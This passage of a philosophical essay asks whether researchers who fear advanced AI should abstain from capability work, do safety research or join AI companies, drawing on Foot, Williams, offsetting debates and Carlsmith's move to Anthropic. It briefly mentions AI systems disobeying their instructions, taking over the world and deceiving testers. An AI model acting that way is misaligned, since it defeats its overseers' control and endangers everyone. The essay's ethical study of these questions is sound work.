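Some scientists would say that a duty to abstain conflicts with freedom of inquiry. But that freedom protects researchers from force and censorship, and a researcher who decides for herself to stop is still free. The objection is stronger against a broad duty. Nobody can predict which results in mathematics or neuroscience will help AI, so a rule against anything that might help would deter people from much good science. But pretraining a frontier model is manufacturing a product as well as inquiry, and the companies that do it keep many of their findings secret.

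Galliott objects that abstaining would mean losing benefits. He thinks AI in weapons could save lives, for example by recognising a Red Cross symbol and calling off a strike, and that Forge ignores this. Matuschak accepts a similar loss. He wouldn't work on self-driving cars until governments do more for the drivers who would lose their jobs, though he knows how many people die on the roads. That seems a lot to give up, which is why the duty to abstain should be narrow.

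The argument for abstaining from work on advanced AI already accounts for the benefits, because a risk is unjustified only if the benefits aren't enough to justify it. Someone who thinks they are enough is denying that building advanced AI is wrong, which is a separate question from whether researchers should abstain if it is. And a researcher who abstains from frontier work can still spend her career on medical AI.

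The researchers who abstain might also be the more cautious ones. Galliott warns that if responsible manufacturers withdraw, less reputable ones will take over. The same could happen among staff, as in the earlier example of a company that loses half its worried researchers. But the warning applies only to people whose caution changes how the work is done. If a pretraining researcher follows the same instructions as her replacement would, her private worries don't make the model safer. Whether someone with more influence may stay for the sake of safety is a separate question.

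The most serious objection is that governments should make the rules. Relying on individual conscience works badly when a few people are enough to do the damage, whereas a law would bind them too. Suppose building advanced AI is unjustified, 2,000 people could lead the work, and 90% of them see that it is wrong and refuse. The 200 who remain may be enough to build it, and they will tend to be the ones who most underestimate the danger. Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg call a version of this problem the "unilateralist's curse" in a 2016 paper.

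Galliott goes further, suggesting that it may be wrong for a designer to refuse work that everyone else has approved and requires of him, and that if the public doesn't endorse a technology, the politicians are responsible for that, not the designer. The first claim doesn't apply here, because the public hasn't approved the attempt to build superintelligence, still less required anyone to join it. The second lets the designer off too easily. Politicians who fail to ban something dangerous share the responsibility, but a man who sells fireworks to children is still to blame even if the council should have stopped him.

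Coxon wants governments or an industry-wide agreement to slow the race, so conscience and law are not entirely alternatives. In 1974, biologists postponed their experiments without waiting for a law, and official guidelines followed within two years. Their restraint gave the authorities time to write the rules, and once these were in force, no scientist had to decide alone how much danger was acceptable.

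## Is a duty to abstain stronger than a duty to do safety research?

A researcher who decides that she ought to give up capability work could do so by becoming a dentist. She would stop adding to the danger from advanced AI, but she would do nothing to reduce it. Some people would say that someone with her skills ought to choose safety research over other work.

A duty to abstain is a negative duty, while a duty to prioritise safety is a positive one. Foot (1967) draws this distinction in *The Problem of Abortion and the Doctrine of the Double Effect*. Negative duties include not killing or robbing people, and positive duties include looking after one's children and, in a loose sense, performing acts of charity. She thinks there is surely something wrong with us that most of us let people in poor countries starve, but that sending them poisoned food would be very different morally.

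People can usually keep all their negative duties at once, and can keep nearly all of them by doing nothing. Positive duties compete for time, because a researcher can't spend the same hour on AI safety and on nursing her father. Fulfilling them also depends on talent and luck. A cook with no technical training can do little safety research, and a promising graduate may apply to 20 safety teams without getting an offer. And nobody has to give up everything to help others. So the duty to abstain applies to everybody but requires almost nothing of most people. Fairly few people have a duty to prioritise safety, but it could take up their whole careers.

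### Four jobs

Suppose a researcher can choose between four jobs, and let one unit of risk be a one-in-a-million chance of extinction, or 8,000 expected deaths. A year of capability work adds two units, or 16,000 expected deaths, which is the earlier estimate for an average capability researcher. A year of safety research removes three units, and a year of unrelated work has no effect. In the fourth job, she spends part of the year making models more powerful and the rest making them safer, which adds two units and removes three. The figures for the other three jobs are invented.

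| Job | Risk added | Risk removed | Change in total risk | If only the total matters | If adding risk is always wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Safety research** | 0 | 3 | −3 | Best | Permissible |
| **Mixed job** | 2 | 3 | −1 | Second best | Forbidden |
| **Unrelated work** | 0 | 0 | 0 | Third | Permissible |
| **Capability work** | 2 | 0 | +2 | Worst | Forbidden |

A consequentialist prefers the mixed job to unrelated work because the mixed job prevents 8,000 expected deaths. Someone who believes in strict negative duties may forbid the mixed job but allow the researcher to do unrelated work, such as selling insurance.

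Moving from capability work to insurance lowers the risk by two units, while moving from insurance to safety research lowers it by three. So even if the duty to abstain is stronger, in the sense that breaking it requires more justification, fulfilling the duty to do safety research may do more good.

### Doing harm and allowing it

Foot compares two people who must each choose between one death and five. The driver of a runaway tram can steer onto either of two tracks, one with five men working on it and the other with one. A judge faces rioters who will kill five hostages unless he frames and executes an innocent man. Most people think the driver should steer towards the one man and the judge should refuse. Foot argues that the driver will injure somebody whatever he does, so he should injure as few people as he can. The judge would have to injure one person to help others, and she thinks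 our duty not to injure people is generally stronger than our duty to help them. She adds that even the strict duty to feed one's own starving children doesn't permit murder.

The principle behind this is the doctrine of doing and allowing, which holds that doing harm is harder to justify than allowing it. Quinn (1989), in *Actions, intentions, and consequences*, defends a version based on rights, but doesn't claim that doing harm is always worse. In his example, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doing vs. Allowing Harm*, the police need less justification than other citizens to enter your home without permission, but an unjustified break-in by police is at least as bad as one by anyone else.

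This helps answer a counterexample from the philosopher James Rachels. Smith drowns his young cousin in the bath to get an inheritance. Jones plans to do the same, but finds his own cousin already unconscious under the water and leaves him there. The two men seem equally wicked, and Rachels concludes that killing is in itself no worse than letting die. But neither man has any justification, so the case can't show whether killing needs a stronger justification than letting die. Likewise, a researcher who found a way to prevent an AI catastrophe and kept it to herself out of spite couldn't defend herself by saying that she never built anything.

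Shelly Kagan, another American philosopher, distrusts this way of arguing because it assumes that a factor which matters in one pair of cases must make the same difference in every other pair. Fiona Woollard agrees in *The Doctrine of Doing and Allowing II*, and gives a pair in which, unlike in Rachels's, the distinction between doing and allowing harm does seem to matter. A mountain rescuer who is driving two dying people to hospital may drive past a man in the path of a boulder, but she may not push the boulder onto him to clear the road. Examples like these show at most that people treat the distinction as important, so its defenders still have to explain why it is.

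Kagan thinks nobody has drawn the line between killing and letting die in a way that both fits our judgements and matters morally. On one test, you merely allow a death if it would have happened even if you had never existed. Kagan imagines a king who refuses food to his starving younger brother, who would have inherited the throne and eaten well if the king had never existed. On this test the king kills his brother, but he plainly just lets him die. On another test, you kill someone if they would have lived had you reacted differently. This removes the distinction altogether, because every failure to save someone then counts as killing.

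The test also fails when somebody else would have done the same harm. Frances Howard-Snyder imagines Franz, an SS officer who tortures a man to death. If Franz had stayed at home, his colleague Hans would have done the same thing at the same time. By this test, Franz merely allowed the death, which is absurd. A capability researcher may make less difference if her company would otherwise have hired somebody else, but that doesn't turn her contribution into a mere failure to help.

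The most promising answer to Kagan appeals to ownership. Quinn argues that if other people could injure you whenever they stood to gain more than you stood to lose, your body would in effect belong to the community. Howard-Snyder objects that this doesn't explain why the right not to be harmed should come first, since we could just as well rank rights over the upper half of the body above rights over the lower half. Woollard tries to explain this with the idea of imposition. She argues that someone who harms you intrudes on what is yours, and that a rule requiring you to rescue others does too, because it puts your body or belongings at their disposal. She thinks nothing is really yours unless you have some protection from both.

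Woollard's argument fits AI fairly well. A model that kills strangers intrudes on them about as severely as possible, while a rule that every able programmer must work on safety would conscript the programmers. But the argument supports only some freedom to refuse safety work. Three units a year amount to preventing 24,000 expected deaths. Even if that figure is a thousand times too high, the remaining 24 is probably more lives than most doctors save in a year. Someone who could do this work for a modest cut in pay needs a better reason to refuse than preferring another job.

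Capability work may not be a clear case of doing harm, either. The researcher gives her employer a method, other people train and release the model, and the model causes the damage. Foot treats removing an obstacle to a harmful sequence of events, which is roughly what enabling is, as a kind of allowing. Christian Barry and Gerhard Øverland argue that we must give up more to avoid enabling harm than to avoid merely allowing it, but less than to avoid doing it. A recruiter for an AI company is probably an enabler. A pretraining researcher designs part of the dangerous system itself, so she is more like someone who mixes one ingredient of a poison.

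People who have already done capability work probably have a stronger duty to do safety research than people who haven't. The philosopher Jason Hanna discusses a poisoner who has put a lethal dose in a teapot and can still warn the man about to drink from it. If she has to choose between warning him and saving five other people from drowning, it seems she must warn him. But if she could reach him only by driving over an innocent person, she mustn't do it, even if five people were about to drink the tea. So preventing harm from one's own past acts is more urgent than ordinary aid, but it doesn't permit new harm. This is a problem for a former capability researcher who takes the mixed job to make amends, because the job may itself do new harm.

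### Can the safety half make up for the capability half?

In *Moral Offsetting*, Foerster imagines Jeff, a vegetarian who starts eating meat. Jeff calculates that giving an extra $200 a year to animal charities prevents as much harm as his eating meat causes, and he would rather do both than neither. The donation might offset the wrongness of eating meat, so that doing both is permissible. Or it might offset only the blame, so that Jeff does something wrong but ends up no worse a person. Moral theories disagree about whether the wrongness can be offset. A theory that requires only that we do enough good over a lifetime could permit Jeff's choice. Kantian ethics arguably can't, because being good to some people doesn't change whether he has mistreated others.

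Foerster excludes cases in which the good act is impossible without the bad one. If you have to step on a man's foot to rescue five people, the rescue simply justifies it. Some mixed jobs are like that, since a researcher may have to train a more powerful model to study behaviour that doesn't appear in weaker ones. But if her employer makes her spend the mornings on pretraining in return for afternoons on safety, she is more like Jeff, who could have given the money and stayed vegetarian. *Can we offset immorality?* (2016), by the philosopher Amanda Askell, considers the objection that people who can offset a bad act could also do the good act without it. For our researcher, that would mean taking the pure safety job.

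Suppose each unit of risk added counts k times as heavily as a unit removed. The mixed job then does more good than harm only if 3 > 2k, that is, if k is below 1.5. Anyone who thinks the judge may not kill one man to save five seems to be using a k of at least five. With a k that high, the job does much more harm than good if we weigh its two halves separately.

Perhaps we should combine the two duties before comparing them. In *Offsetting Harm*, Deigan (2021) describes a machine that is about to give an innocent person a painful shock. The more weight there is on a scale, the more the shock will hurt. A bystander puts on a one-pound weight and takes off a two-pound weight. Removing a weight without adding one would have cost him a large fee. Deigan thinks the bystander acts permissibly, even though the weight he added makes the shock worse than it would be without it. Deigan concludes that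 the rule against doing harm should be a rule against adding more to a harm than one takes away.

The mixed job resembles this case because other people have already created the danger, and the researcher adds two units to it and removes three. Deigan also thinks the swap would be permissible even if the victim explicitly objected. If he is right, the lack of public consent is a weaker objection to a job that lowers everyone's risk than to building advanced AI.

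It matters a great deal whether the person put at risk is the same person made safer. Barry and Cullity (2021) ask when a risk-reducing act can make a risky one permissible. In a reply to a critic, *Do we impose undue risk when we emit and offset?*, they imagine people whose motor boats leak poison into a river. Meg goes boating but runs a machine that removes as much poison from the same river, so nobody downstream is more likely to be harmed. Greg also goes boating but runs his machine in a different river. He makes one group of people safer and another less safe, and it isn't clear how he can justify that to the group he endangers.

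When the risk is extinction, the researcher in the mixed job is like Meg, because everyone is in danger together. Each person's chance of dying falls by one in a million, so nobody can complain of being worse off on the evidence, and the value of k no longer matters. But for other harms the researcher may be like Greg. If her pretraining work helps to put translators out of work, her research on preventing an AI takeover doesn't make up for their lost jobs.

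The timing of the two halves matters too. Suppose the capability half adds to the risk straight away and the safety half takes ten years to help. A man who would have died of old age in five years gets only the extra risk. Barry and Cullity discuss this problem for greenhouse gases, where they think a short delay hardly matters. They take an estimate that one person's lifetime emissions shorten other people's lives by about six months in total, and calculate that offsetting the emissions a year late reduces that loss to about four hours. But their calculation relies on the gases staying in the air for over a thousand years, and people who expect advanced AI within ten years can't treat a delay of several years as small.

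Safety research mostly works on other people's systems, and it is less clear whether this matters. Barry and Cullity think that removing greenhouse gases can cancel the risk from one's own emissions, but that paying other people not to emit can't. A safety researcher whose method makes rival companies' models less dangerous seems closer to someone who pays others not to emit, or to a boater who hands out filters for other people's engines. Berkey (2024), in *When Is It Permissible to Impose and Offset Risks?*, is sceptical of the distinction. Most people who drink from the river would be too, if the filters made the water just as safe.

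The researcher could also be wrong about the three units. Safety projects often fail, so her estimate might be an average based on a 30% chance of removing ten units. If the evidence supports only a 15% chance, the average falls to 1.5 units, and the mixed job makes everybody less safe. People who want a job have a motive to believe the higher number.

### "Don't build it, but if you do, build it safely"

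People who oppose advanced AI often tell developers not to build it, and add that if they do build it, they should build it safely. This is sensible advice, but it is surprisingly hard to fit into a logic of "ought". James Forrester showed why in 1984 with an argument about a gentle murder:

1. Smith ought not to murder Jones.
2. If Smith murders Jones, he ought to murder him gently.
3. Smith does murder Jones.
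4. So Smith ought to murder Jones gently.
5. Nobody can murder someone gently without murdering him. So Smith ought to murder Jones.

The last step assumes that if we ought to do something, we ought to do whatever it logically requires. A company could use the same reasoning to get from "we are building advanced AI" to "we ought to build it safely", and then to "we ought to build it".

Roderick Chisholm described a related puzzle in 1963. A man ought to go and help his neighbours, and he ought to see to it that if he goes, he tells them he is coming. If he doesn't go, he ought not to tell them he is coming. He doesn't go. Simple rules of inference then imply both that he ought to tell them he is coming and that he ought not to.

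The usual solution is to rank the possibilities. "If you build it, you ought to build it safely" then means that the best possibilities in which you build it are those in which you build it safely. If not building is better still, the company ought not to build, and deciding to build anyway doesn't make its duty to build safely unconditional. A company with excellent safety standards may therefore have followed the conditional advice and still broken its duty not to build.

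### The all or nothing problem

The philosopher Joe Horton published a puzzle in 2017 about a collapsing building. Two children are about to be crushed. You can save one or both, but either way you will lose your arms. It seems permissible to save neither, because nobody has to make such a sacrifice. It also seems wrong to save only one, since you could save the other without losing anything more. But then someone who isn't going to save both apparently ought to save neither, which can't be right, because a child would die for nothing.

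Suppose our researcher works in finance, and that the safety job and the mixed job would each cut her salary by the same amount. If the cut is painful enough, she is permitted to stay in finance. It would be wrong for her to take the mixed job, because it costs her as much as the safety job and leaves everyone with two more units of risk. But the mixed job is better for everyone than finance, so it would be perverse to advise her to stay where she is.

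Horton answers that if you are willing to make the sacrifice, you ought to save both children. The size of the sacrifice made it permissible to do nothing, but you can't appeal to that if you are going to make the sacrifice anyway. So if the researcher is willing to take the pay cut, she ought to take the safety job. Similarly, a company may have no duty to build a medical AI, but if it builds one, it must not skip a cheap safety test, even if the untested system would save more lives than no system at all. The conclusion changes if the safety job would require a much larger sacrifice than the mixed job, or if nobody offers it to her. She is then more like Deigan's bystander, who could do better only by paying a large fee.

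### Professor Procrastinate

Suppose she could take the safety job, but knows that she won't. If she turns down the mixed job, she will stay in finance. Frank Jackson and Robert Pargetter introduced a case with this structure in 1986. Professor Procrastinate has an invitation to review a book, and he is the best person to do it. It would be best for him to accept and write the review. But he knows that if he accepts, he will put it off and never write it, which is the worst outcome. If he declines, somebody else will write a decent review.

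Possibilists say that he ought to accept, because accepting is part of the best thing he could do. Actualists, including Jackson and Pargetter, say that he ought to decline, because of what would actually happen if he accepted. Actualists would let the researcher take the mixed job, since it lowers the risk by one unit and she would otherwise do nothing to lower it. Possibilists say that taking it is wrong, because she could lower the risk by three units. Foerster notes that an actualist who judges acts only by their results must allow an avoidable harm whenever the agent does at least as much good as harm and would otherwise have done neither. Some philosophers take this as a reason to reject actualism. The result is odd because it gives more freedom to people who would otherwise help nobody.

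It is better to combine the two views, as the advice about building safely does. She ought to take the safety job, and if she won't, she ought to take the mixed job rather than stay in finance. The second part doesn't make it permissible for her to refuse the safety job.

She might also share the professor's weakness. If she takes the mixed job, she might slide into doing only the capability half as deadlines approach. If the chance of this is q, the expected change in risk is −1 × (1 − q) + 2q = 3q − 1. She would do better to decline if q is above a third.

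Safety researchers face a similar question about developers, who perhaps ought to stop but will probably carry on. Actualists and possibilists disagree about how far someone may take her own future choices as given, but even a possibilist can take other people's choices as given. A possibilist editor who expects Professor Procrastinate not to write his review, for example, would plan the issue without it. So safety researchers can prepare for the AI that companies are likely to build, even if they think nobody should build it. A chief executive can't treat his own company's plan to build it as given in the same way, because he could change that plan.

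But preparing for superintelligence can make it more likely. If every safety researcher talks as though it is inevitable, politicians may see no point in trying to stop it. Researchers can reduce this risk by saying publicly that they would prefer companies to stop building it, just as a doctor can treat a smoker's lungs and still tell him to quit.

### Does safety research speed up AI?

Safety research can also make AI more useful, and therefore more profitable, which complicates our assumption so far that a year of it makes people safer. In 2022, OpenAI researchers used people's ratings of a language model's answers to train it to follow instructions, and presented this as work on alignment. People preferred answers from the researchers' 1.3-billion-parameter model to those from GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters. Later that year the company used similar methods to make ChatGPT, and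 its rivals hurried to catch up.

Safety research may also speed up AI development by reassuring people. Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne point out in *AI Safety* that AI which seems safe will attract more funding, and that this could make a disaster happen sooner. Lawmakers may also see less need for rules if companies can point to large safety teams.

On the earlier figures, each lost day of safety research adds about 55 units of risk, so a safety researcher who removes three units does more good than harm unless she brings advanced AI forward by more than about 79 minutes. That is about one and a half times the 53 minutes by which the average capability researcher brings it forward each year. Someone who tests models for signs of deception is very unlikely to speed up the field that much. Someone who invents a training method that every company adopts could easily do so, though if others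 would soon have found the same method, both the benefit and the harm she causes are smaller. The objection is therefore a good reason to choose projects carefully, but a poor reason to avoid safety research altogether.

### The doomed climber

Cappelen and his co-authors also have a more surprising argument, which would apply even if safety research worked as intended. You are watching a rock climber who is certain to fall. She is four feet up and asks you for chalk, which would help her grip. If you refuse, she will soon fall and perhaps break some bones. If you give it to her, she will climb higher and the fall may kill her. So you shouldn't give her the chalk. They apply the same reasoning to AI:

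1. A serious failure is certain to happen. (They suggest counting any event directly responsible for at least 10,000 deaths.)
2. The more powerful we expect AI to be when it first fails, the worse we should expect things to be.
3. If we adopt safety measures, we should expect AI to be more powerful when it first fails.
4. If we expect an act to make things worse, we shouldn't do it.
5. So we shouldn't adopt safety measures.

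They offer this as a puzzle for people who work on AI safety, and they don't extend it to safety in general. Sterilising a scalpel, for instance, doesn't help anyone make a more dangerous scalpel.

An optimist will deny that failure is certain, because safety might improve faster than the danger grows. Cappelen and colleagues reply that every safety measure depends on fallible people and equipment. They add that near-perfect safety gets harder to achieve the closer one gets, just as a bullseye gets harder to hit as it shrinks, whereas doing damage takes no precision. Using AI to improve safety might not help enough, because it could be disastrous if AI's power to do harm got ahead of safety even briefly. They make similar replies to people who hope to limit the damage after a failure, and add that deaths cannot be undone.

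The argument can hold even if there is some doubt about the first premise. Suppose that without safety measures an early failure kills 10,000 people, and that safety measures prevent it but leave a chance p of a later failure that kills all eight billion. The measures increase expected deaths if p is above 10,000 ÷ 8,000,000,000, or one in 800,000, and hardly anyone thinks p is lower than that.

But this calculation assumes that the early failure ends the danger. A climber who falls has to start again from the ground, but a company whose model fails still has its chips and training methods and can continue from where it was. Cappelen and colleagues acknowledge this difficulty with the example of a terrorist who plans to blow up a village, then a town, then a city. If you can stop only the first attack, you should obviously stop it, even though the first successful attack will then be a bigger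 one. They reply that with AI we can't be sure the later disasters will happen anyway, and that destroying the village might put people on guard and so make the town safer.

So the argument depends on how likely an early disaster would be to make everybody give up advanced AI for good. Suppose the risk of extinction is 20%, and safety measures would reduce it to 18% but also prevent the early disaster. If the disaster would have a chance s of making everybody give up advanced AI, the risk without the measures is 20% × (1 − s), which is lower than 18% only if s is above 10%. The history of other technologies isn't enough to determine s. The *Hindenburg* fire of 1937 killed 36 people and more or less ended passenger airships. After the Chernobyl accident of 1986, Italy closed its nuclear power stations, but France kept building them. For everybody to give up advanced AI, all the leading countries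 would have to abandon it, as Italy abandoned nuclear power.

An early disaster might instead lead to a pause. If safety research cuts the risk by a tenth each year, a one-year pause would also bring it down to 18%. But the pause would help only because safety researchers used it, so this isn't an argument against safety research as a whole. Failures can also slow companies down without killing anyone. Nobody died in the hacks of summer 2026, but OpenAI suspended training of its most capable models that September.

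There is also the moral objection that someone who withholds a safety measure so that 10,000 deaths will serve as a warning is using those deaths as a means. Foot says that when people deliberately let a beggar starve because they need bodies for medical research, we are inclined to see this as a breach of a negative duty, even though they merely let him die. Cappelen and colleagues think it would be a bit desperate to escape their argument by rejecting the fourth premise, that we should never do what we expect to make things worse. Rejecting it seems less desperate when it would require us to let thousands of people die as a warning to everyone else.

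If the climber is certain to fall, the best advice is to come down, so the argument supports a duty to abstain better than it supports building AI without safety measures. Cappelen and colleagues mention a ban on some kinds of AI research as one possible consequence. The argument also counts more heavily against some safety research than other safety research. A method that lets a company deploy a stronger model sooner is like chalk that helps the climber get higher before she falls. Cappelen and colleagues allow that handles fixed to the rock might be a good idea, because she could grab them as she fell. A test that shows a government when a model has become too dangerous is more like telling the climber how high she is, which gives her a reason to stop.

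## May someone who fears the technology work for a company that builds it?

Safety researchers can work for universities, charities or government institutes instead of the companies they worry about. But the companies have the most capable models and many of the jobs, so someone who thinks it wrong to build advanced AI may be able to do the most for safety by joining a company that builds it.

### George and the weapons laboratory

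Philosophers often discuss choices like this using Bernard Williams's example of George, from *Utilitarianism: For and Against* (Smart and Williams, 1973). George has just finished his doctorate in chemistry and can't find work. His health is poor, his wife has to support the family, and the strain is harming their small children. An older chemist offers to get him a decently paid job researching chemical and biological weapons. George opposes these weapons. The older chemist isn't keen on them either, but he says that if George refuses, the job will go to a man with no scruples, who will probably speed up the research.

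Utilitarians should say that George obviously ought to take the job, since his family will be better off and the weapons will be developed more slowly. Williams thinks this answer is wrong. He objects to what he calls negative responsibility, the idea that we are as responsible for what we knowingly fail to prevent as for what we do. This idea makes George's decision depend on how zealous another chemist is. It also treats George's opposition to these weapons as one preference among many, which he must set aside whenever other people's plans mean that acting on it would make things worse overall. But George may have built his life around that opposition. Williams thinks that demanding he set it aside cuts him off from his own convictions, and so attacks his integrity in the most literal sense.

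A consequentialist may reply that George is squeamish, because he refuses to take part even though his refusal means the weapons arrive sooner. Williams answers that this assumes the utilitarian view, on which George should treat his revulsion as just an unpleasant feeling that hardly matters beside other people's lives. George sees it as expressing his judgement that the work is wrong, and calling him squeamish doesn't show that he has judged badly.

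A better consequentialist reply starts from George's own commitment. Williams mentions the abolition of chemical and biological warfare as a cause someone might devote himself to. If that is George's cause, he may serve it best by taking the job and working slowly. Integrity requires him to refuse only if his commitment is to have no part in such weapons.

Williams doesn't think integrity always outweighs the consequences. In his companion case, a botanist called Jim comes across soldiers who are about to shoot twenty captives in a South American town. The captain offers to free the rest if Jim shoots one. Williams supposes the utilitarian is probably right that Jim should do it, but denies that this is obvious. The stakes in AI are more like Jim's than George's. But the captives are begging Jim to accept, and the public has made no such request of AI researchers.

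### When the job is safety research

George would be doing the work he opposes. A safety researcher at an AI company wants to prevent a catastrophe, and if the job matches its description, she will spend her days trying to do that. Her case is more like one in which the laboratory asks George to develop antidotes. He might dislike his employer and fear that good antidotes would encourage it to handle deadlier germs, but the work itself wouldn't go against his convictions. Williams's objection does apply to her if the company moves her to product work or expects her to defend a release she thinks is reckless.

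The argument that somebody else would do the job makes a harmful job look less harmful, but it also makes a useful job like hers look less useful. On the earlier figures, a safety researcher removes three units of risk a year. If the runner-up for her post would have removed 2.5 units, hiring her removes only an extra half a unit, or 4,000 expected deaths. She would do more good by removing one unit a year at a charity that couldn't otherwise fill its vacancy.

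People who apply for capability jobs can't easily use George's argument. He would slow the research down because he is the less zealous candidate, but companies try to hire whoever will do the work best. According to 80,000 Hours' *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (2023), a guide from a careers charity for people who want to do good, a job offer is a reason to think you would do the work better than the next person, which is bad if the work is harmful. The high salaries and fast hiring also suggest that the companies are short of talent, so one more willing applicant probably means more work gets done. 80,000 Hours adds that if you believe the work is harmful, there is a strong common-sense case for not doing it yourself even if it will happen anyway, and Williams would agree.

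### Carlsmith's reasons for joining Anthropic

In November 2025 Joe Carlsmith left Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker where he had studied AI risk for almost seven years, to help Anthropic write the document that sets out how its model Claude should behave. He published a long post about the decision, and much of it reads like an argument against taking the job.

He put the chance that this technology destroys humanity's future in double digits. He thought that Anthropic might cause the catastrophe or play an important part in it, and that everyone who works there should face this. In his view, no private company should be able to impose such a risk, and the direct benefits of advanced AI, such as better medicine, don't currently justify it. He also didn't think any company had an adequate plan. The best plan he knew of, which he had spent much of the year working out, was to get lucky or to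 have imperfect AI systems solve the safety problem in a hurry.

His argument for joining anyway runs roughly as follows:

1. Someone may work for an AI company if her own work there does more good than harm and breaks no other moral rule.
2. Leading companies can do some valuable things better than outsiders can, such as studying the newest models and publishing evidence of dangerous behaviour.
3. Carlsmith's work on Claude's character is one of these things, and will probably do more good than harm.
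4. Working there breaks no other moral rule.
5. So he may join.

None of these premises requires Anthropic to do more good than harm overall. Carlsmith thinks it probably does, but he is less sure than he would like to be, and says his decision doesn't depend on it. He knows safety researchers at institutions he considers much more likely to be harmful, and thinks they are right to work there.

Carlsmith admits a serious doubt about the third premise. Most of the danger may come from AI systems that disobey their instructions, in which case better instructions won't help much. It is much easier to write "do not take over the world" than to build a system that complies. If 90% of the risk came from disobedience, perfect instructions could remove at most a tenth of it. He gives this doubt some weight but still thinks the work is worth trying, partly because he expects to learn a lot.

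The fourth premise rests almost entirely on intuition. He grants that working for a harmful institution might be wrong even if the results were good, but when he thinks of people such as Hubinger and Ethan Perez, another safety researcher at Anthropic, he has a fairly strong sense that they are acting rightly. Reasoning from particular cases is legitimate, and Foot does the same with her judge and her tram driver. But nearly everyone agrees that the judge shouldn't frame an innocent man, whereas critics of AI companies dispute whether people like Hubinger should work there. The intuition also covers only safety researchers, so it doesn't help someone who wants to do pretraining.

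Carlsmith relies on intuition again when he judges Anthropic as a whole. He imagines the AI industry with and without the company, and feels worse about the industry without it. He warns that this comparison can mislead, because if Anthropic didn't exist, many of its staff might be doing safety research elsewhere. He accepts that the company already employs a worryingly large share of the field, and says he is mostly "biting the bullet" on adding to that share.

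Some people who fear AI think they should concentrate on restraining the companies from outside. Carlsmith agrees that restraint matters a great deal, but he thinks insiders can promote it too, for example by sharing evidence of danger. He also points out that a pause mainly provides time for safety research, so somebody has to do that research.

### Equity and silence

Several readers questioned Carlsmith's equity in Anthropic, since an employee who persuades the company to stop may lose a fortune. One reader thought anyone whose job might involve judging a model unsafe should refuse equity as a basic precaution. Carlsmith replied that the conflict of interest was real, and worst for the company's leaders. But he said he might give the money away, or use it to support his family and his own projects, and he wasn't willing to turn it down casually. He decided to accept it for now and keep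 the question open.

An Anthropic employee argued in the same discussion that equity had only a tiny effect on his judgement compared with his social circle and high-status job. Another reader answered that people don't notice everything that influences them. Even if the employee is right, social pressure hardly justifies adding a financial incentive that pushes in the same direction.

Giving the money to charity doesn't remove the conflict of interest. Another employee explained that Anthropic matches equity donations from relatively early staff three to one, up to half of what they hold. Someone with $4 million in equity could donate $2 million, and the company would add $6 million. If a pause halved the share price, she would lose $1 million of what she had kept, and her charities would lose $4 million. The more she cares about those charities, the more reluctant she may be to recommend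 the pause.

If safety staff refused equity and capability staff didn't, safety staff would earn much less, and Carlsmith suggests this could put good researchers off safety work. Companies could avoid that by paying safety staff the same total in cash. A reader pointed out that holding shares has one advantage, because colleagues may take a warning more seriously from someone who will lose money if they act on it. The public, though, will probably trust someone without shares more.

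Other readers were concerned about what Carlsmith would be free to say, and whether he would say it. Anthropic had agreed that he needed approval only for writing about his work there. He could publish anything else if he made clear that he spoke for himself. One reader asked whether the company's lobbyists shared his views, since its lobbying didn't seem to reflect them. Another asked why he hadn't signed the Statement on Superintelligence. Carlsmith answered that he wanted to think through its condition of strong public support, and that he might still sign. His caution is reasonable, given how vague the condition is. But an employee can be free to speak and still say less than the public needs to hear, and Carlsmith had written that he wouldn't consider it his duty to object every time he disagreed with Anthropic.

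### Complicity

Complicity means sharing in a wrong that other people commit, by contributing to it or taking part in it. The American philosopher Christopher Kutz emphasises taking part. In *Complicity* (2000), he discusses the Allied bombing of Dresden in 1945, which involved so many aircraft that no single crew made a noticeable difference to the firestorm. Kutz still holds each airman accountable, because each intentionally did his part in a joint attack.

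Chiara Lepora and Robert Goodin put more weight on causal contribution. In *On Complicity and Compromise* (2013), they argue that a person is complicit if she knowingly does something that contributes, or could contribute, to a wrong. Sharing the wrongdoer's purpose makes this worse but isn't necessary. They discuss the camps to which Rwandans fled after the genocide of 1994. Some of the killers controlled the camps and used the aid to rebuild their forces. The aid workers hated what these men had done but still helped them. The French section of Médecins Sans Frontières withdrew that autumn, while others stayed to look after the refugees. Lepora and Goodin think that complicity always counts against an act, but that the good the act makes possible can sometimes outweigh it.

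People can also help a company by making it look respectable. A commenter on *Why I think it's net harmful to do technical safety research*, a forum post, asked whether recommending jobs at AI companies gives the companies a "halo". Carlsmith worried about this too, and wrote his post partly so that nobody would mistake his joining Anthropic for approval of everything it does.

| | Does the work contribute to building advanced AI? | Do they share the company's purpose? | Do they lend it credibility? |
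|---|---|---|---|
| **Safety staff** | Usually a little, and more if their methods make models easier to sell. | Only in part, if they would be glad to see the whole industry stop. | Often a lot. The company can cite them as proof that it is careful. |
| **Capability staff who hope to gain influence** | Yes, from their first day. | Yes. They mean to help build the model, whatever else they hope for. | Some, if they are publicly known to worry. |
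| **Outside contractors** | A firm that supplies training data contributes much more than one that tests for dangers. | Usually not. They sell a service. | Testers lend a great deal, and data suppliers very little. |

On Kutz's view, people who work on capabilities to gain influence are the clearest case of complicity, because their motive doesn't change what they have agreed to do. Lepora and Goodin would ask whether the influence is worth the added risk. Suppose a researcher adds two units of risk a year for five years, hoping to reach a position where she could remove 100 units. She needs more than a 10% chance of getting there and using the position well. If the company would otherwise have hired someone almost as good, so that only a tenth of the added risk is due to her, the threshold falls to 1%. Her case therefore depends on how replaceable she is, and the job offer suggests the company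 doesn't think she's easy to replace.

Contractors who test models can limit their complicity in an unusual way, by publishing bad results. If a contract lets the company suppress those results, the testers can't correct the impression that they have approved the model, so they should turn the contract down.

Even someone who is right to stay may have something to regret. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bernard Williams* illustrates Williams's view with a ship's officer who beats drowning people away from an overcrowded lifeboat to save those already in it. On this view, the officer did what he had to, but his anguish afterwards is still justified. A safety researcher who helped to release a model that later killed people could be justified in feeling a similar anguish, even if she had been right to stay.

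### What 80,000 Hours advises

Thoughtful people disagree widely about whether somebody who wants to reduce AI risk should take a job that makes AI more capable, as the replies in 80,000 Hours' *Anonymous advice* show. The charity asked 22 people and published all 11 answers it received.

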